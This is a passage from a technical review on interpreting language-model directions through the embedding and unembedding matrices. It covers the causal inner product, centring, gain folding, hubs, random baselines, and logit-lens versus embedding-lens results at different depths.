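Training alone can't make the ordinary dot product the right one, because the loss depends only on the products of hidden states with output rows. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every row $u$ with $Au$ and every final hidden state $h$ with $A^{-\top}h$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

In an untied model with RMSNorm, some of these replacements can be made in practice. For example, multiplying the first gain by ten and dividing the first column of W_U by ten changes no logit. But a hidden-state difference of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while an output-row difference of (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.2. Yao and colleagues make the same point about probe weights and steering vectors, which transform in opposite ways under a change of coordinates, so a cosine between them has no meaning until the researcher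 chooses an inner product and states the choice. Multiplying each output row by the gains before the lookup removes the ambiguity that the gains cause, but not the effect of an uneven $\Sigma$.

### Tests of the causal inner product

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, with 4 to 63 word pairs for each. Twenty-two concepts came from a standard set of analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one was the difference between common and uncommon synonyms. They used only words that are single tokens, which ruled out words such as "princess".

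For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the difference between the two left-out words onto it. These differences lined up with the direction much better than differences between random words did. The clear exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product, and the larger inner products were mainly between related concepts, such as verb forms or languages.

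They then added $\lambda_W = \Sigma^{-1}\gamma_W$ for gender to the final hidden state of prompts that should end in "king". After "Long live the", "queen" became the top prediction and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top prediction became "woman". Larger additions steadily raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king".

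The odds result is weaker evidence than the use of fifteen prompts suggests. Adding $\alpha\lambda_W$ after the last layer changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by $\alpha\,(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}) \cdot \lambda_W$, which doesn't depend on the hidden state. The change is therefore the same for every prompt, and the experiment tests only the arrangement of about four rows in $W_U$. It does confirm that the conversion keeps gender and capitalisation separate, which is what matters for a lookup.

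#### When ordinary dot products are good enough

In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were already nearly at right angles by ordinary cosine. The causal inner product mainly helped with concepts such as word frequency, which had high ordinary cosines with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma 2B, ordinary cosines did not reflect the concepts, but the causal inner product still did. Park and colleagues suggest that tying may be the reason, because it makes the origin of the output rows meaningful. A shift common to all rows can't be the whole explanation, since it cancels in every difference between two words. A very uneven spread of the rows around their mean would make ordinary cosines fail in this way.

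Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a reason why ordinary dot products work as well as they do. Let $v$ be the output-row difference for a concept, and let $h_1$ and $h_0$ be hidden states from two texts that fix the concept in opposite ways. To make the wrong word very unlikely in both texts, training has to make $v \cdot h_1$ large and $v \cdot h_0$ very negative, so each gradient step moves $v$ towards $h_1$ and away from $h_0$, and moves $h_1$ and $h_0$ in opposite directions along $v$. Jiang and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, $v$ and $h_1 - h_0$ end up parallel.

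In their simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two kinds of difference was 0.97 to 0.99. In LLaMA-2 7B, tested on translated sentences from books, the hidden-state difference between French and Spanish aligned better with matching word differences than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The simulated models are a best case because they had no layers and could adjust each text's vector freely. In a real model, the measuring and changing directions should overlap but not coincide.

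#### Right angles as weak evidence

The main criticism concerns the near-right angles between concepts. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied the same transformation to concepts that shouldn't show this structure. They used a follow-up paper's method and code for hierarchies of concepts, such as mammals within animals. The vectors for joy and sadness looked unrelated, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five categories filled with random objects gave the same pattern as real ones, and so did an untrained, random unembedding matrix.

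Part of the reason is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the transformation behind the causal inner product, also evens out the spread of the rows and removes much of what made them overlap. Right angles are therefore not evidence that a model uses a concept. This criticism undermines the use of right angles to show that $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the correct conversion, but it doesn't affect the two conditions on $\lambda_W$, which follow from the softmax.

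Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) take the criticism into account in *When Language Representations Interact*. They studied 28 pairs of languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and looked at which concepts are not at right angles. These exceptions followed known relationships between languages, which random vectors wouldn't explain. However, related languages also share spellings, so some of the overlap may come from the particular tokens in the word pairs. Adding the converted directions shifted the odds of individual words but gave only limited control over the models' generated text.

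The theory also applies only to the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that it starts from the softmax of final hidden states and output rows, which doesn't describe earlier layers. In the studies they review, steering for sentiment or against toxic language works best in the middle layers and weakens towards the last. Multiplying a mid-layer steering vector by $\Sigma$ or $\Sigma^{-1}$ may still give a better list of nearest tokens, but no theorem supports it.

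### Directions with little effect on any logit

Some directions hardly separate tokens. A singular value decomposition of W_U finds d perpendicular directions in the hidden space, and a step of length one along the k-th direction changes the logits by a vector whose length is the singular value $\sigma_k$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so it makes sense to subtract the mean row from W_U before the decomposition. The average squared logit change for a unit direction $x$ is then $x^\top \Sigma x$, where $\Sigma$ is the same covariance matrix as before.

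The weak directions are the ones with small $\sigma_k$. The earlier example gains one if its output rows become (0, −1, 0.02) for "cat", (0.6, −0.8, −0.01) for "dog" and (0.8, 0.6, 0.01) for "car". A lookup of (0, 0, 1) then returns cat, car, dog, as if the direction were about cats, because a lookup ranks tokens however small the differences between their scores. But moving ten units along this direction raises the logit of "cat" relative to "dog" by only 0.3, whereas moving ten units along (1, 0, 0) raises the logit of "car" relative to "cat" by 8.

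#### What weak directions are for

A model can use weak directions to carry information between layers without disturbing its predictions. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), Cancedda divided the singular directions of the token matrices into bands and filtered them out of the hidden states of LLaMA-2 models. The weakest band carried the signal for attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in a text, that attract much of the attention from later positions. The models could lose large parts of the other bands and still predict well, as long as the attention sinks kept working. A direction in the weakest band can therefore be very important to a model even when its nearest tokens are meaningless.

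Weak directions can also affect the final prediction through the normalisation. Suppose a hidden state has length 3, and a layer adds a component of length 4 at a right angle to it, along a direction with no effect on the logits. The total length becomes 5, so the final normalisation shrinks the original part to 3/5 of its previous size. The top token's lead over the runner-up falls from 5 logits to 3, and its odds against the runner-up fall from about 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes neurons that work this way. Applying the logit lens to such a neuron's output would not reveal its function.

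#### Concepts without tokens

A direction can also represent a concept that no single token expresses. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give truthfulness as an example. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but none of its tokens makes it untrue, and truthfulness has no word pair like "king" and "queen". They instead compute a direction from pairs of contrasting prompts. They subtract one hidden state from the other in each pair, scale each difference to a standard length, and add up the results.

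Nguyen and Leng try both ordinary length and a length proportional to how much the difference would change the logits, after subtracting the mean row. The second definition gives the most weight to prompt pairs whose differences hardly affect the logits. A direction built this way could contain a large component that W_U can't label, even if it works well for steering.

A direction without a matching word pair can still have meaningful neighbours. A direction for truthfulness, for example, might also promote words such as "false" or "indeed", which would then appear among its nearest tokens in W_U. The effect on the logits has to be measured for each direction.

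### Telling the causes apart

It helps to check first that the direction itself is reliable. If it comes from data, a researcher can estimate it separately from each half of the data and compare the two results. If their cosine similarity is low, the estimate is unreliable, and changing the matrix won't help.

The next step is to measure how much the direction affects the logits. For a direction $x$ of length one, a suitable ratio is

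$$r(x) = \frac{x^\top \Sigma x}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)/d}$$

where $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the output rows, after multiplying them by the final gains. The ratio averages 1 over random directions. A value of 0.01 would mean that the direction spreads the logits only a tenth as much as a typical random direction does, so its list in W_U deserves little trust. A direction that merely follows the axes of W_E should give a value near 1, unless the model keeps its input rows among the weak directions of W_U. Since directions can be mixtures, it also helps to remove the component along the weakest singular directions and repeat the lookup with what remains. In an untied model, a clear list in W_E together with a very low ratio suggests information about the input that the model keeps away from its predictions.

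If the ratio is ordinary and W_E gives a sensible list, the most likely cause is that the two matrices use different axes. To test this, one can fit a rotation or linear map from the rows of W_E to those of W_U, apply it to the direction and look up the result in W_U. The fit should leave out the tokens on the W_E list, because a map trained on them could reproduce the list simply because it was fitted to them. A few thousand other tokens should also be left out to test the map. If it can't match those tokens to their rows in W_U, its failure on the direction is uninformative. In a tied model, the corresponding test uses the effective embeddings that the first block computes, if the model has them.

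The covariance test depends on where the direction came from. A difference between final hidden states is a changing direction, and multiplying it by $\Sigma$ gives the corresponding measuring direction. A difference between output rows is a measuring direction, and multiplying it by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the changing direction. This second conversion is riskier because $\Sigma^{-1}$ enlarges the weak directions most, along with any errors in them, which matters for concepts with only four or five word pairs. The researcher can score the direction against chosen word pairs before and after the conversion, with the random categories of Golechha and colleagues as a control. If the right pairs stand out only after the conversion and the random categories never do, the uneven covariance was the cause.

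A direction can fail all of these tests and still change the model's behaviour when a researcher adds it at the layer it came from. Then later layers are using information that neither matrix can express as a list of tokens, and the researcher has to label the direction from another source, such as the texts in which it is most active.

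## Scoring neighbours: dot products, cosines, centring and chance levels

The results of a nearest-token lookup depend on the scoring method as well as the matrix, because dot products and cosines can rank the same rows differently. A top score also means little unless the researcher knows how high an unrelated direction would score.

### The free shift in W_U

Adding the same vector $c$ to every row of W_U changes every logit by $c\cdot h$, which leaves the loss unchanged, as with Adam's shift of the mean row. When the final hidden states span the whole space, no other change to W_U alone has this property. If each row $v$ changes by its own $\delta_v$, the log-odds of tokens $a$ and $b$ change by $(\delta_a - \delta_b)\cdot h$, which is zero for every final hidden state $h$ only if $\delta_a = \delta_b$. Training therefore determines W_U only up to a shared shift.

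Such a shift also doesn't change dot-product rankings, but it can change cosines greatly. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 220/221, or about 0.995.

The order of a cosine list can change too. Against the direction (1, 0), the row (2, 2) has a cosine of 0.71 and the row (1, 0) has a cosine of 1. Adding (0, −2) to both rows gives (2, 0) and (1, −2), whose cosines are 1 and 0.45. The dot products are 2 and 1 both before and after the shift.

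The loss does not determine the mean row $\mu$ of W_U, and Adam's unequal step sizes make it large in practice. Cosines with the raw rows thus depend partly on an arbitrary vector. Stollenwerk and colleagues describe the effect on hidden states. The mean logit for a hidden state $h$ equals $\mu\cdot h$. When $\mu$ is large and lies partly along $h$, almost every row has a similar cosine with $h$. Subtracting $\mu$ from every row brings these cosines close to zero without changing the standard deviation of the logits.

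Some training methods make the choice of shift less arbitrary. Weight decay favours the shift that puts the mean row at zero, because that minimises the total squared row length, but Stollenwerk and colleagues do not count it among the methods that remove the shift. The z-loss, which recent OLMo models use, penalises the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator. If all 50,304 logits were equal, this penalty would be zero when each logit was −10.8, not 0, so the z-loss doesn't centre the rows either. Gemma 2 replaces each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$. Logits of 10 and 5 then differ by 4.7, but if a shift first raises both by 30, they differ by only 1.4. A shift therefore changes Gemma 2's probabilities, though not the order of its tokens.

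None of this stops a researcher from centring a copy of W_U for a lookup, since the model keeps its own matrix.

### The mean row of W_E

Adding $c$ to every row of W_E adds it to the residual stream at every position before the first layer, which generally changes the predictions. In GPT-2, subtracting $c$ from every position vector restores the original stream. GPT-2 also uses W_E as its unembedding matrix, but there the shift adds the same amount to every logit at a given position, so the probabilities don't change. Most newer models have no position vectors from which to subtract $c$.

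In those models, the mean row of W_E is part of the layers' input. Centring W_E is still reasonable for labelling, because a component that all tokens share doesn't help distinguish them. But the model may use that component, whereas centring W_U doesn't change the loss.

The direction may need centring as well. A hidden state from an early layer can still contain the mean row of W_E, a component that the centred rows lack. Subtracting that layer's average hidden state over many texts mostly removes this component. The difference between two hidden states does not need centring, because the subtraction already cancels the common part.

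### Folding in the final gains

With RMSNorm, the final gains $w$ multiply the hidden state before it meets W_U. They can equally well multiply the rows:

$$u_v \cdot \left(w \odot \frac{h}{r}\right) = \frac{1}{r}\,(w \odot u_v)\cdot h$$

Here $r$ is the typical size of a coordinate of $h$. A direction from the residual stream should be scored against the folded rows $\tilde u_v = w \odot u_v$. For example, the direction (1, 1) has raw scores of 1 and 2 against the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). With gains of 3 and 0.5, the folded rows are (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the scores become 3 and 1 and the order reverses.

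W_E does not need the gains folded in, because its rows enter the same residual stream that the direction comes from. A tied model therefore still has two sets of reference vectors, the shared rows for input lookups and those rows multiplied by the gains for output lookups.

LayerNorm requires two more adjustments. It subtracts the mean of the hidden state's coordinates from each coordinate, so each folded row should be centred in the same way. It also adds a bias vector $b$, which contributes a fixed score $u_v\cdot b$ to token $v$ at every position. This score doesn't depend on the direction being looked up, so a lookup of a probe or a steering vector should leave it out.

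#### A direction is only part of a hidden state

The final normalisation rescales the whole stream, not each vector in it. When a small vector $\delta$ joins a hidden state $h$ just before an RMSNorm, the logit of token $v$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta z_v \approx \frac{\tilde u_v\cdot\delta}{r} - z_v\,\frac{h\cdot\delta}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

The first term is the dot product by which a lookup ranks tokens. The second term scales all the logits by the same factor, and is zero when $\delta$ is orthogonal to $h$.

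Normalising $\delta$ on its own treats it as a complete hidden state. Suppose the stream has width 2,048 and length 100, and a steering vector has length 5. RMSNorm, before applying its gains, would stretch the vector alone to a length of about 45. When the whole stream is normalised, the vector contributes a length of only about 2.3. Looking up the vector alone therefore overstates its effect on the logits twentyfold, which makes the softmax probabilities far too concentrated on the top tokens. The ranking is still correct with RMSNorm, but LayerNorm's bias can change the ranking too.

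#### Embedding scale factors

The Gemma models multiply each row of W_E by $\sqrt{d}$ before it enters the stream, as the original transformer did. At a width of 2,048, the factor is about 45. It doesn't change cosines or rankings in W_E, because it applies equally to every row. But a researcher who subtracts a token's embedding from a hidden state, or adds a row to the stream, has to include the factor, or the vector will be about 45 times too short. The unembedding in a tied Gemma model uses the same rows without this factor.

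### Long rows and rare tokens

A dot product is the cosine times both lengths. For a direction of length 1, a row of length 4 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 1.2, ahead of a row of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6, which scores 0.6. Long rows therefore tend to appear near the top and bottom of a dot-product ranking. Among 50,304 random rows of equal length, each has a 0.002% chance of ranking first for a random direction, but a row twice as long as the others has about a 2% chance.

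In GPT-2 Small, these long rows mostly belong to tokens that the model rarely generates. Yamagiwa and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between each row's length and its fixed score from the final LayerNorm's bias. They used this score as a stand-in for how readily the model generates a token in any context. Many of the longest rows belonged to rare tokens, including glitch tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which are vocabulary entries so rare in the training data that their vectors are poorly trained. But some glitch tokens had short rows.

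The bias score is only a proxy for generation probability, and the finding covers one tied model. The finding agrees with the negative correlation between length and frequency that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found under standard Adam. But in untied OLMo-1B, early in training, more frequent tokens had longer output rows over much of the frequency range. Dot products therefore favour different tokens in different models, and a plot of row length against token frequency shows which.

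Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how much row length affects lookups. Each attention head reads and writes through a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and the researchers ranked tokens by the length of their rows' projections onto it. They compared four ways of preparing the rows and averaged the results over the 144 heads and their four weight matrices.

| Preparation of the rows | Rank correlation between row length and score |
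|---|---|
| none | 0.73 |
| centring | 0.61 |
| scaling to length one | −0.39 |
| centring, then scaling to length one | −0.15 |

Without scaling, a token's score depended largely on its row length. Scaling alone over-corrected and nearly destroyed the relation between a row's product with the bias vector before and after scaling. Centring first preserved that relation because it removed the mean row $\mu$, a component shared by every token. Without centring, scaling turns this component into $\mu/\lVert u_v\rVert$, which varies with row length. The component is large in GPT-2 Small, where the average cosine between a row and the mean row is 0.518 before centring and −0.005 after.

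Cosine ignores row length, which matters in W_U because, at a given angle, the same step along a direction changes a token's logit more if its row is longer. A researcher who wants to know which tokens a direction promotes therefore needs the dot product with the folded rows, even if it brings up rare tokens. Centred cosine is better for finding which token's row the direction resembles.

Length matters less in W_E. In a model without position vectors, the first block normalises the row before using it, which removes almost all information about its length. Cosine is therefore the natural score for finding which input token a direction resembles, although the row's length still affects how much later additions change the residual stream's direction.

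### Hubs

Hubs, which are items that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others, can fill a nearest-token list whatever direction is being inspected. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, counted hubs in five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They listed the ten nearest neighbours of every item in a set and called an item a hub if it appeared in at least 100 of these lists, ten times as many as expected if neighbours were mutual.

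They began with the comparison that the model makes, between a final hidden state and the rows of W_U. For 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections, every model had about 500 hubs, and at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations of more than 10,000 passages. The hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break, and they varied with the text. For Pythia's hubs on passages from the Pile, the number of top-ten lists that included a hub had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the token's frequency in the Pile, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books.

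Nielsen and colleagues call these hubs benign. When Pythia's top prediction for a passage from the Pile was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. But a hub that is good for prediction can still be useless as a label. "The" near the top of a logit-lens list may be a sensible continuation without helping to distinguish this hidden state from thousands of others.

Comparing hidden states with each other produced harmful hubs, which were neighbours of passages with unrelated meanings. Comparing the rows of W_U with each other also produced harmful hubs. The table gives the number of hubs among these rows and, in brackets, the number of neighbour lists that contain the most common hub. The cosine column comes from distances between rows scaled to length one, which give the same ranking as cosine similarity.

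| Model | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 219 (7,010) | 213 (480) | 82 (6,849) |
| OLMo-7B | 182 (16,758) | 2 (153) | 11 (416) |
| OPT-6.7B | 121 (49,567) | 131 (17,868) | 61 (15,035) |
| Mistral-7B | 92 (15,492) | 42 (5,908) | 72 (19,930) |
| Llama-3-8B | 154 (75,630) | 157 (9,633) | 115 (34,902) |

In Llama-3-8B, one token was a Euclidean neighbour of more than half the vocabulary. Most of these hubs, tokens that are neighbours of many others, were junk, such as line breaks followed by long runs of spaces, a padding marker and OPT's "madeupword0000". OLMo's hubs were word fragments such as "glimp" and "supernat". The number of tokens that had a hub as a neighbour did not follow the hub's token frequency.

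Row length probably explains part of the difference between the columns. Short rows tend to rank higher under Euclidean distance and long rows under dot products, while length has no effect under cosine. In every model, the most common hub appears in far fewer lists under cosine than under Euclidean distance, but only OLMo loses nearly all its hubs. Training also affects the number of hubs. Under cosine, Pythia had none after 16,000 steps, eight after 64,000 and 213 at the end.

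Nielsen and colleagues attribute harmful hubs mainly to the concentration of distances. In a high-dimensional space, random points are nearly equally far apart, so a point slightly closer to the centre becomes a neighbour of very many others. They proved that the model's own probabilities do not have this problem unless they approach a uniform distribution. However, Llama, Mistral and OLMo had junk hubs even though the distances between their rows showed no clear concentration, so the explanation is incomplete.

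They did not test probes, steering vectors or other directions against W_U. A cosine search with such a direction is closer to comparing rows with each other than to the model's own prediction, so junk hubs are the greater risk. They expected W_E to behave like W_U but did not test this. Some frequent neighbours in W_E are meaningful. *Representational Capacity* describes tokens that are the single nearest neighbour of ten or more others because they anchor a family of spelling variants.

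### How high a random direction scores

The cosine between a random direction and a fixed row has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and is close to normally distributed when $d$ is large. The probability that it exceeds $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-dt^2/2}$. With V independent rows, the best cosine lies near the value that about one row should exceed:

$$V e^{-dt^2/2} \approx 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln V}{d}}$$

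For V = 50,304 and d = 2,048, this gives 0.10. The approximation leaves out a factor that makes high values rarer, so the best cosine is slightly lower on average, at about 0.093, and the tenth-best is about 0.08. Noise therefore produces a list whose scores fall gradually from 0.09 to 0.08.

The estimate depends much more on width than on vocabulary size. Doubling the vocabulary raises it only from 0.103 to 0.106, while using GPT-2 Small's width of 768 raises it to 0.17. The highest cosine also increases with the number of directions searched. Among 10,000 random directions, the highest cosine with any row is around 0.14, so a researcher who searches thousands of sparse-autoencoder features for striking labels needs a higher threshold.

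*Representational Capacity* fits a similar formula, $\sqrt{3.03\ln k/d}$, to simulations with $k$ random vectors. The formula gives 0.13 for the same vocabulary and width, but this value is for the closest pair among all the vectors, not the best match for one direction.

### A baseline from random directions

Real rows and real directions are not spread evenly over the space. If directions have covariance $C$ and centred rows have covariance $M$, an unrelated pair has a typical squared cosine of about

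$$\frac{\text{tr}(CM)}{\text{tr}(C)\,\text{tr}(M)}$$

The mean squared cosine of an unrelated pair equals $1/d$ if either set is spread evenly. If both sets have half their variance in the same 10 of 2,048 dimensions, the typical cosine of an unrelated pair rises from 0.022 to 0.16, above the estimated highest cosine among 50,304 random rows. Random directions used to measure the chance level therefore need the same covariance as the real ones, because the typical cosine of evenly spread directions stays at 0.022 however uneven the rows are.

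1. Collect $n$ directions of the same kind as the one under study, such as hidden states from the same layer, and subtract their mean $m$.
2. Draw an independent standard normal number $g_i$ for each and form $x = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i g_i\,(h_i - m)$. This random direction has the covariance of the collection.
3. Score about 1,000 such directions in W_E and W_U, with the same folding, centring and similarity measure as for the real direction.
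4. Find where the real direction's top score falls among the random top scores in each matrix.

For a raw hidden state, $m$ should be added back to each random direction, because the hidden state also contains $m$. If a steering vector has no natural collection of similar vectors to compare it with, differences between hidden states from random pairs of texts are a reasonable substitute.

Suppose a direction's top cosine is 0.21 in W_E and 0.24 in W_U. If only 1% of the random directions have a top cosine above 0.15 in W_E, while half have one above 0.26 in W_U, the W_E list deserves more attention. The raw scores aren't directly comparable because the two matrices have different spreads.

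The same random directions expose hubs. A token that appears in many of their lists says little when it appears in the real one. For dot products, a researcher can correct every token at once by dividing its score by its usual spread:

$$\frac{x\cdot\tilde u_v}{\sqrt{\tilde u_v^\top C\,\tilde u_v}}$$

The correction removes the advantage of long rows and of rows along the most variable dimensions. The corrected list contains the tokens that a direction promotes more than similar directions do, which may not be the tokens it promotes most.

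Random mixtures of hidden states still contain traces of real concepts, so some of their nearest-token lists will look sensible. They are therefore useful for checking a researcher's judgement as well as the scores. If someone who doesn't know which lists are real can label the random ones just as easily, the labels are not evidence. An unusually high score is better evidence that a direction lies close to certain rows, but only intervening on the model can establish what the direction does.

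## Which matrix reads hidden states at which depth

The residual stream starts from W_E and ends at W_U. This suggests reading early layers with W_E and late layers with W_U, but it doesn't establish how far into the stack each matrix remains useful.

### The rule and the blended decoder

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, state this rule for Llama and Mistral. Their tool displays a grid with the top token for every layer and text position. They write that because these models have separate matrices, earlier layers tend to be much more interpretable with W_E and later layers with W_U. By default, the tool blends the two according to depth. At layer $l$ of $L$, it uses the matrix

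$$W^{(l)} = \left(1-\frac{l}{L}\right) W_E + \frac{l}{L}\, W_U$$

A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the score of token $v$ is

$$\hat h \cdot w_v^{(l)} = \left(1-\frac{l}{L}\right) \hat h\cdot e_v + \frac{l}{L}\,\hat h\cdot u_v$$

where $\hat h$ is the hidden state divided by the typical size of its coordinates. The blend is just a weighted sum of the two ordinary scores. It adds no information to two separate lookups and can hide what they show. Suppose that, halfway up the stack, one token scores 10 with W_E and 0 with W_U, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 6 with both. The blended scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the top token is one that neither matrix ranks first.

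The weights also reflect each matrix's influence only if the two sets of scores have a similar spread. If the W_U scores vary four times as much as the W_E scores, the two matrices have equal influence at $l/L = 1/5$, around layer 6 of 32, and W_U has more influence after that. Dividing each set of scores by its standard deviation over the vocabulary would correct this. InTraVisTo can apply the final gains to the hidden state before the lookup, but in a blend this also changes the W_E scores, which shouldn't include them.

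Brunello and colleagues support the rule by inspecting heat maps rather than by measurement. The top token's probability is high at the bottom of a column, where the input token enters, and again near the top, where the prediction settles. Both results follow almost by construction, because the tool compares a row of W_E with W_E itself at the bottom and repeats the model's own output step at the top. The rule can therefore be tested only in the layers in between.

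Separate lookups with W_E and W_U showed that the input token and the output token often coexisted in the hidden state throughout the stack, instead of the first giving way to the second. The output token often had a high probability even in the first layers. This is possible because a token's rows in the two matrices are nearly orthogonal, so a hidden state can have a large component along one token's input row and another token's output row. The W_E lookup therefore shows whether the current token is still present, and the W_U lookup shows whether a prediction has formed. At a given layer, both lookups can work, or neither can.

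Brunello and colleagues therefore added a mode that runs both lookups and displays whichever top token has the higher probability. This comparison also depends on scale, because larger scores make the softmax more concentrated. Showing both lists would avoid the problem.

### Measurements on image tokens

The most systematic comparison of the two lenses by depth uses vision-language models. In these models, an image encoder turns each image patch into a vector, and a small network called a connector maps that vector into the language model's input embedding space. Krojer and colleagues trained connectors for nine combinations of three language models and three image encoders, keeping the language models' weights fixed. They also tested six existing vision-language models.

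For each of the nine models, each lens and each of nine layers, Krojer and colleagues took 100 patches. They gave GPT-5 the five highest-ranked words for each patch, along with the image and an outline of the patch. GPT-5 counted a patch as interpretable if at least one word named something in the patch, described a related concept or named something elsewhere in the image. The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.68.

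The averages given earlier, 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens, cover all 15 models and all layers. Krojer and colleagues' own method, which uses the hidden states of caption words as reference vectors, reached 68%. The results for the nine trained models differ greatly between language models:

| Language model | Embedding lens, all layers | Logit lens, early layers | Logit lens, late layers | Caption words, all layers |
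|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 34–62% | under 25% | 60–80% | mostly 60–85%, about 53% at the end for some |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–50% | under 25% | rises with one of three image encoders | mostly 60–85% |
| Qwen2-7B | under 20% | under 25% | rises with two of three image encoders | mostly 60–85% |

The logit lens follows the rule in six of the nine models, improving markedly towards the output. The embedding lens does not clearly follow the rule. It works reasonably well at every depth in OLMo-7B but poorly even at the input in Qwen2-7B. All three language models have untied embedding and unembedding matrices, so tying can't explain the difference. With 100 patches, each point on these curves has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between OLMo and Qwen2.

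In most of the existing models, both token lenses averaged between 11% and 35%, but the embedding lens reached 70% in Molmo-72B. Caption words reached 86% in Molmo-7B-D but only 33% to 35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The abstract's claim that most image tokens are interpretable in every model and layer is therefore too strong.

The judging favours methods that describe the patch over methods that predict what follows it. When a patch contained the written word "couch", the logit lens gave "potato", which is a good continuation but doesn't describe the patch. Caption words also have an advantage because they come from descriptions of scenes, while a vocabulary is full of word fragments and code. But this advantage can't account for most of the 68%. When Krojer and colleagues applied the caption method to a connector after only 100 training steps, about 12% of patches were interpretable.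 When they trained a connector to identify only whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the image, the interpretable share fell from 72% to 38%.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares the lenses without a judge. It checks whether each object label that people assigned to an image in the COCO collection, such as "dog", appears among the five nearest tokens of any of that image's vectors. In LLaVA-1.5 at two sizes, InternVL-3 and Qwen2.5-VL, the embedding lens matched more labels than the logit lens in the early and middle layers. This supports the rule, but the test is lenient because an image with 500 patches produces up to 2,500 tokens, any of which can match a label.

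Fan and colleagues also found that about 40% of the image vectors carried almost no information specific to the image, and that removing them didn't harm performance. The embedding lens still gives these vectors labels. One group was consistently nearest to the fragment "igh" and another to "jav". These fragments made it easy to track the groups from layer to layer, but they didn't describe the vectors.

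### How much of this applies to text

Image vectors aren't rows of W_E, so the embedding lens isn't guaranteed to work on them at the input the way it is for text tokens. They may even enter the model already resembling hidden states from its middle layers. Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors at the input were usually most similar to the hidden states of caption words at layers 8 to 16, and Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from vector lengths. An "early" layer therefore doesn't mean the same thing for an image token as for a text token.

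Image tokens also change less than text tokens through the layers. In the nine trained models, the cosine between an image token's vector and its starting vector often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Length is a likely reason, as the image vectors were often 10 to 100 times longer than text vectors. Each block takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input, so its update doesn't grow with the vector's length and barely changes the direction of a very long vector. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the cosine for image tokens fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

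The logit lens is also at a disadvantage on images. Krojer and colleagues trained their connectors only on the caption that follows the image, so that training never gave the model a correct next token at an image position, whereas every position in text has one. The lens's low scores on image tokens are therefore weak evidence of how well W_U reads text.

#### How long the input token stays visible

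A cosine of 0.4 doesn't mean that W_E has stopped working on text. If the blocks have added a vector $\Delta$ at a right angle to the token's original row $e_s$, the cosine between the hidden state and that row is

$$\cos(h, e_s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}, \qquad k = \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\lVert e_s\rVert}$$

A cosine of 0.4 corresponds to $k \approx 2.3$, even though the original row is still fully present. Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096 and about 128,000 tokens, so by the earlier estimate a random direction's best cosine would be around 0.076. The input token could then stay at the top of the list until the additions were about 13 times as long as its row. But real hidden states aren't evenly spread, and a component common to a whole layer can lift hubs above the input token. The token's rank is therefore a better test than its cosine.

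How long the input token stays highly ranked differs from model to model. In GPT-2, it falls quickly in the ranking, as nostalgebraist found in *interpreting GPT*. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token. Both models use the same matrix for input embedding and unembedding, so the logit lens also compares hidden states with the rows of the input embedding. GPT-2 ties these matrices too, so tying doesn't determine how long the input token stays highly ranked.

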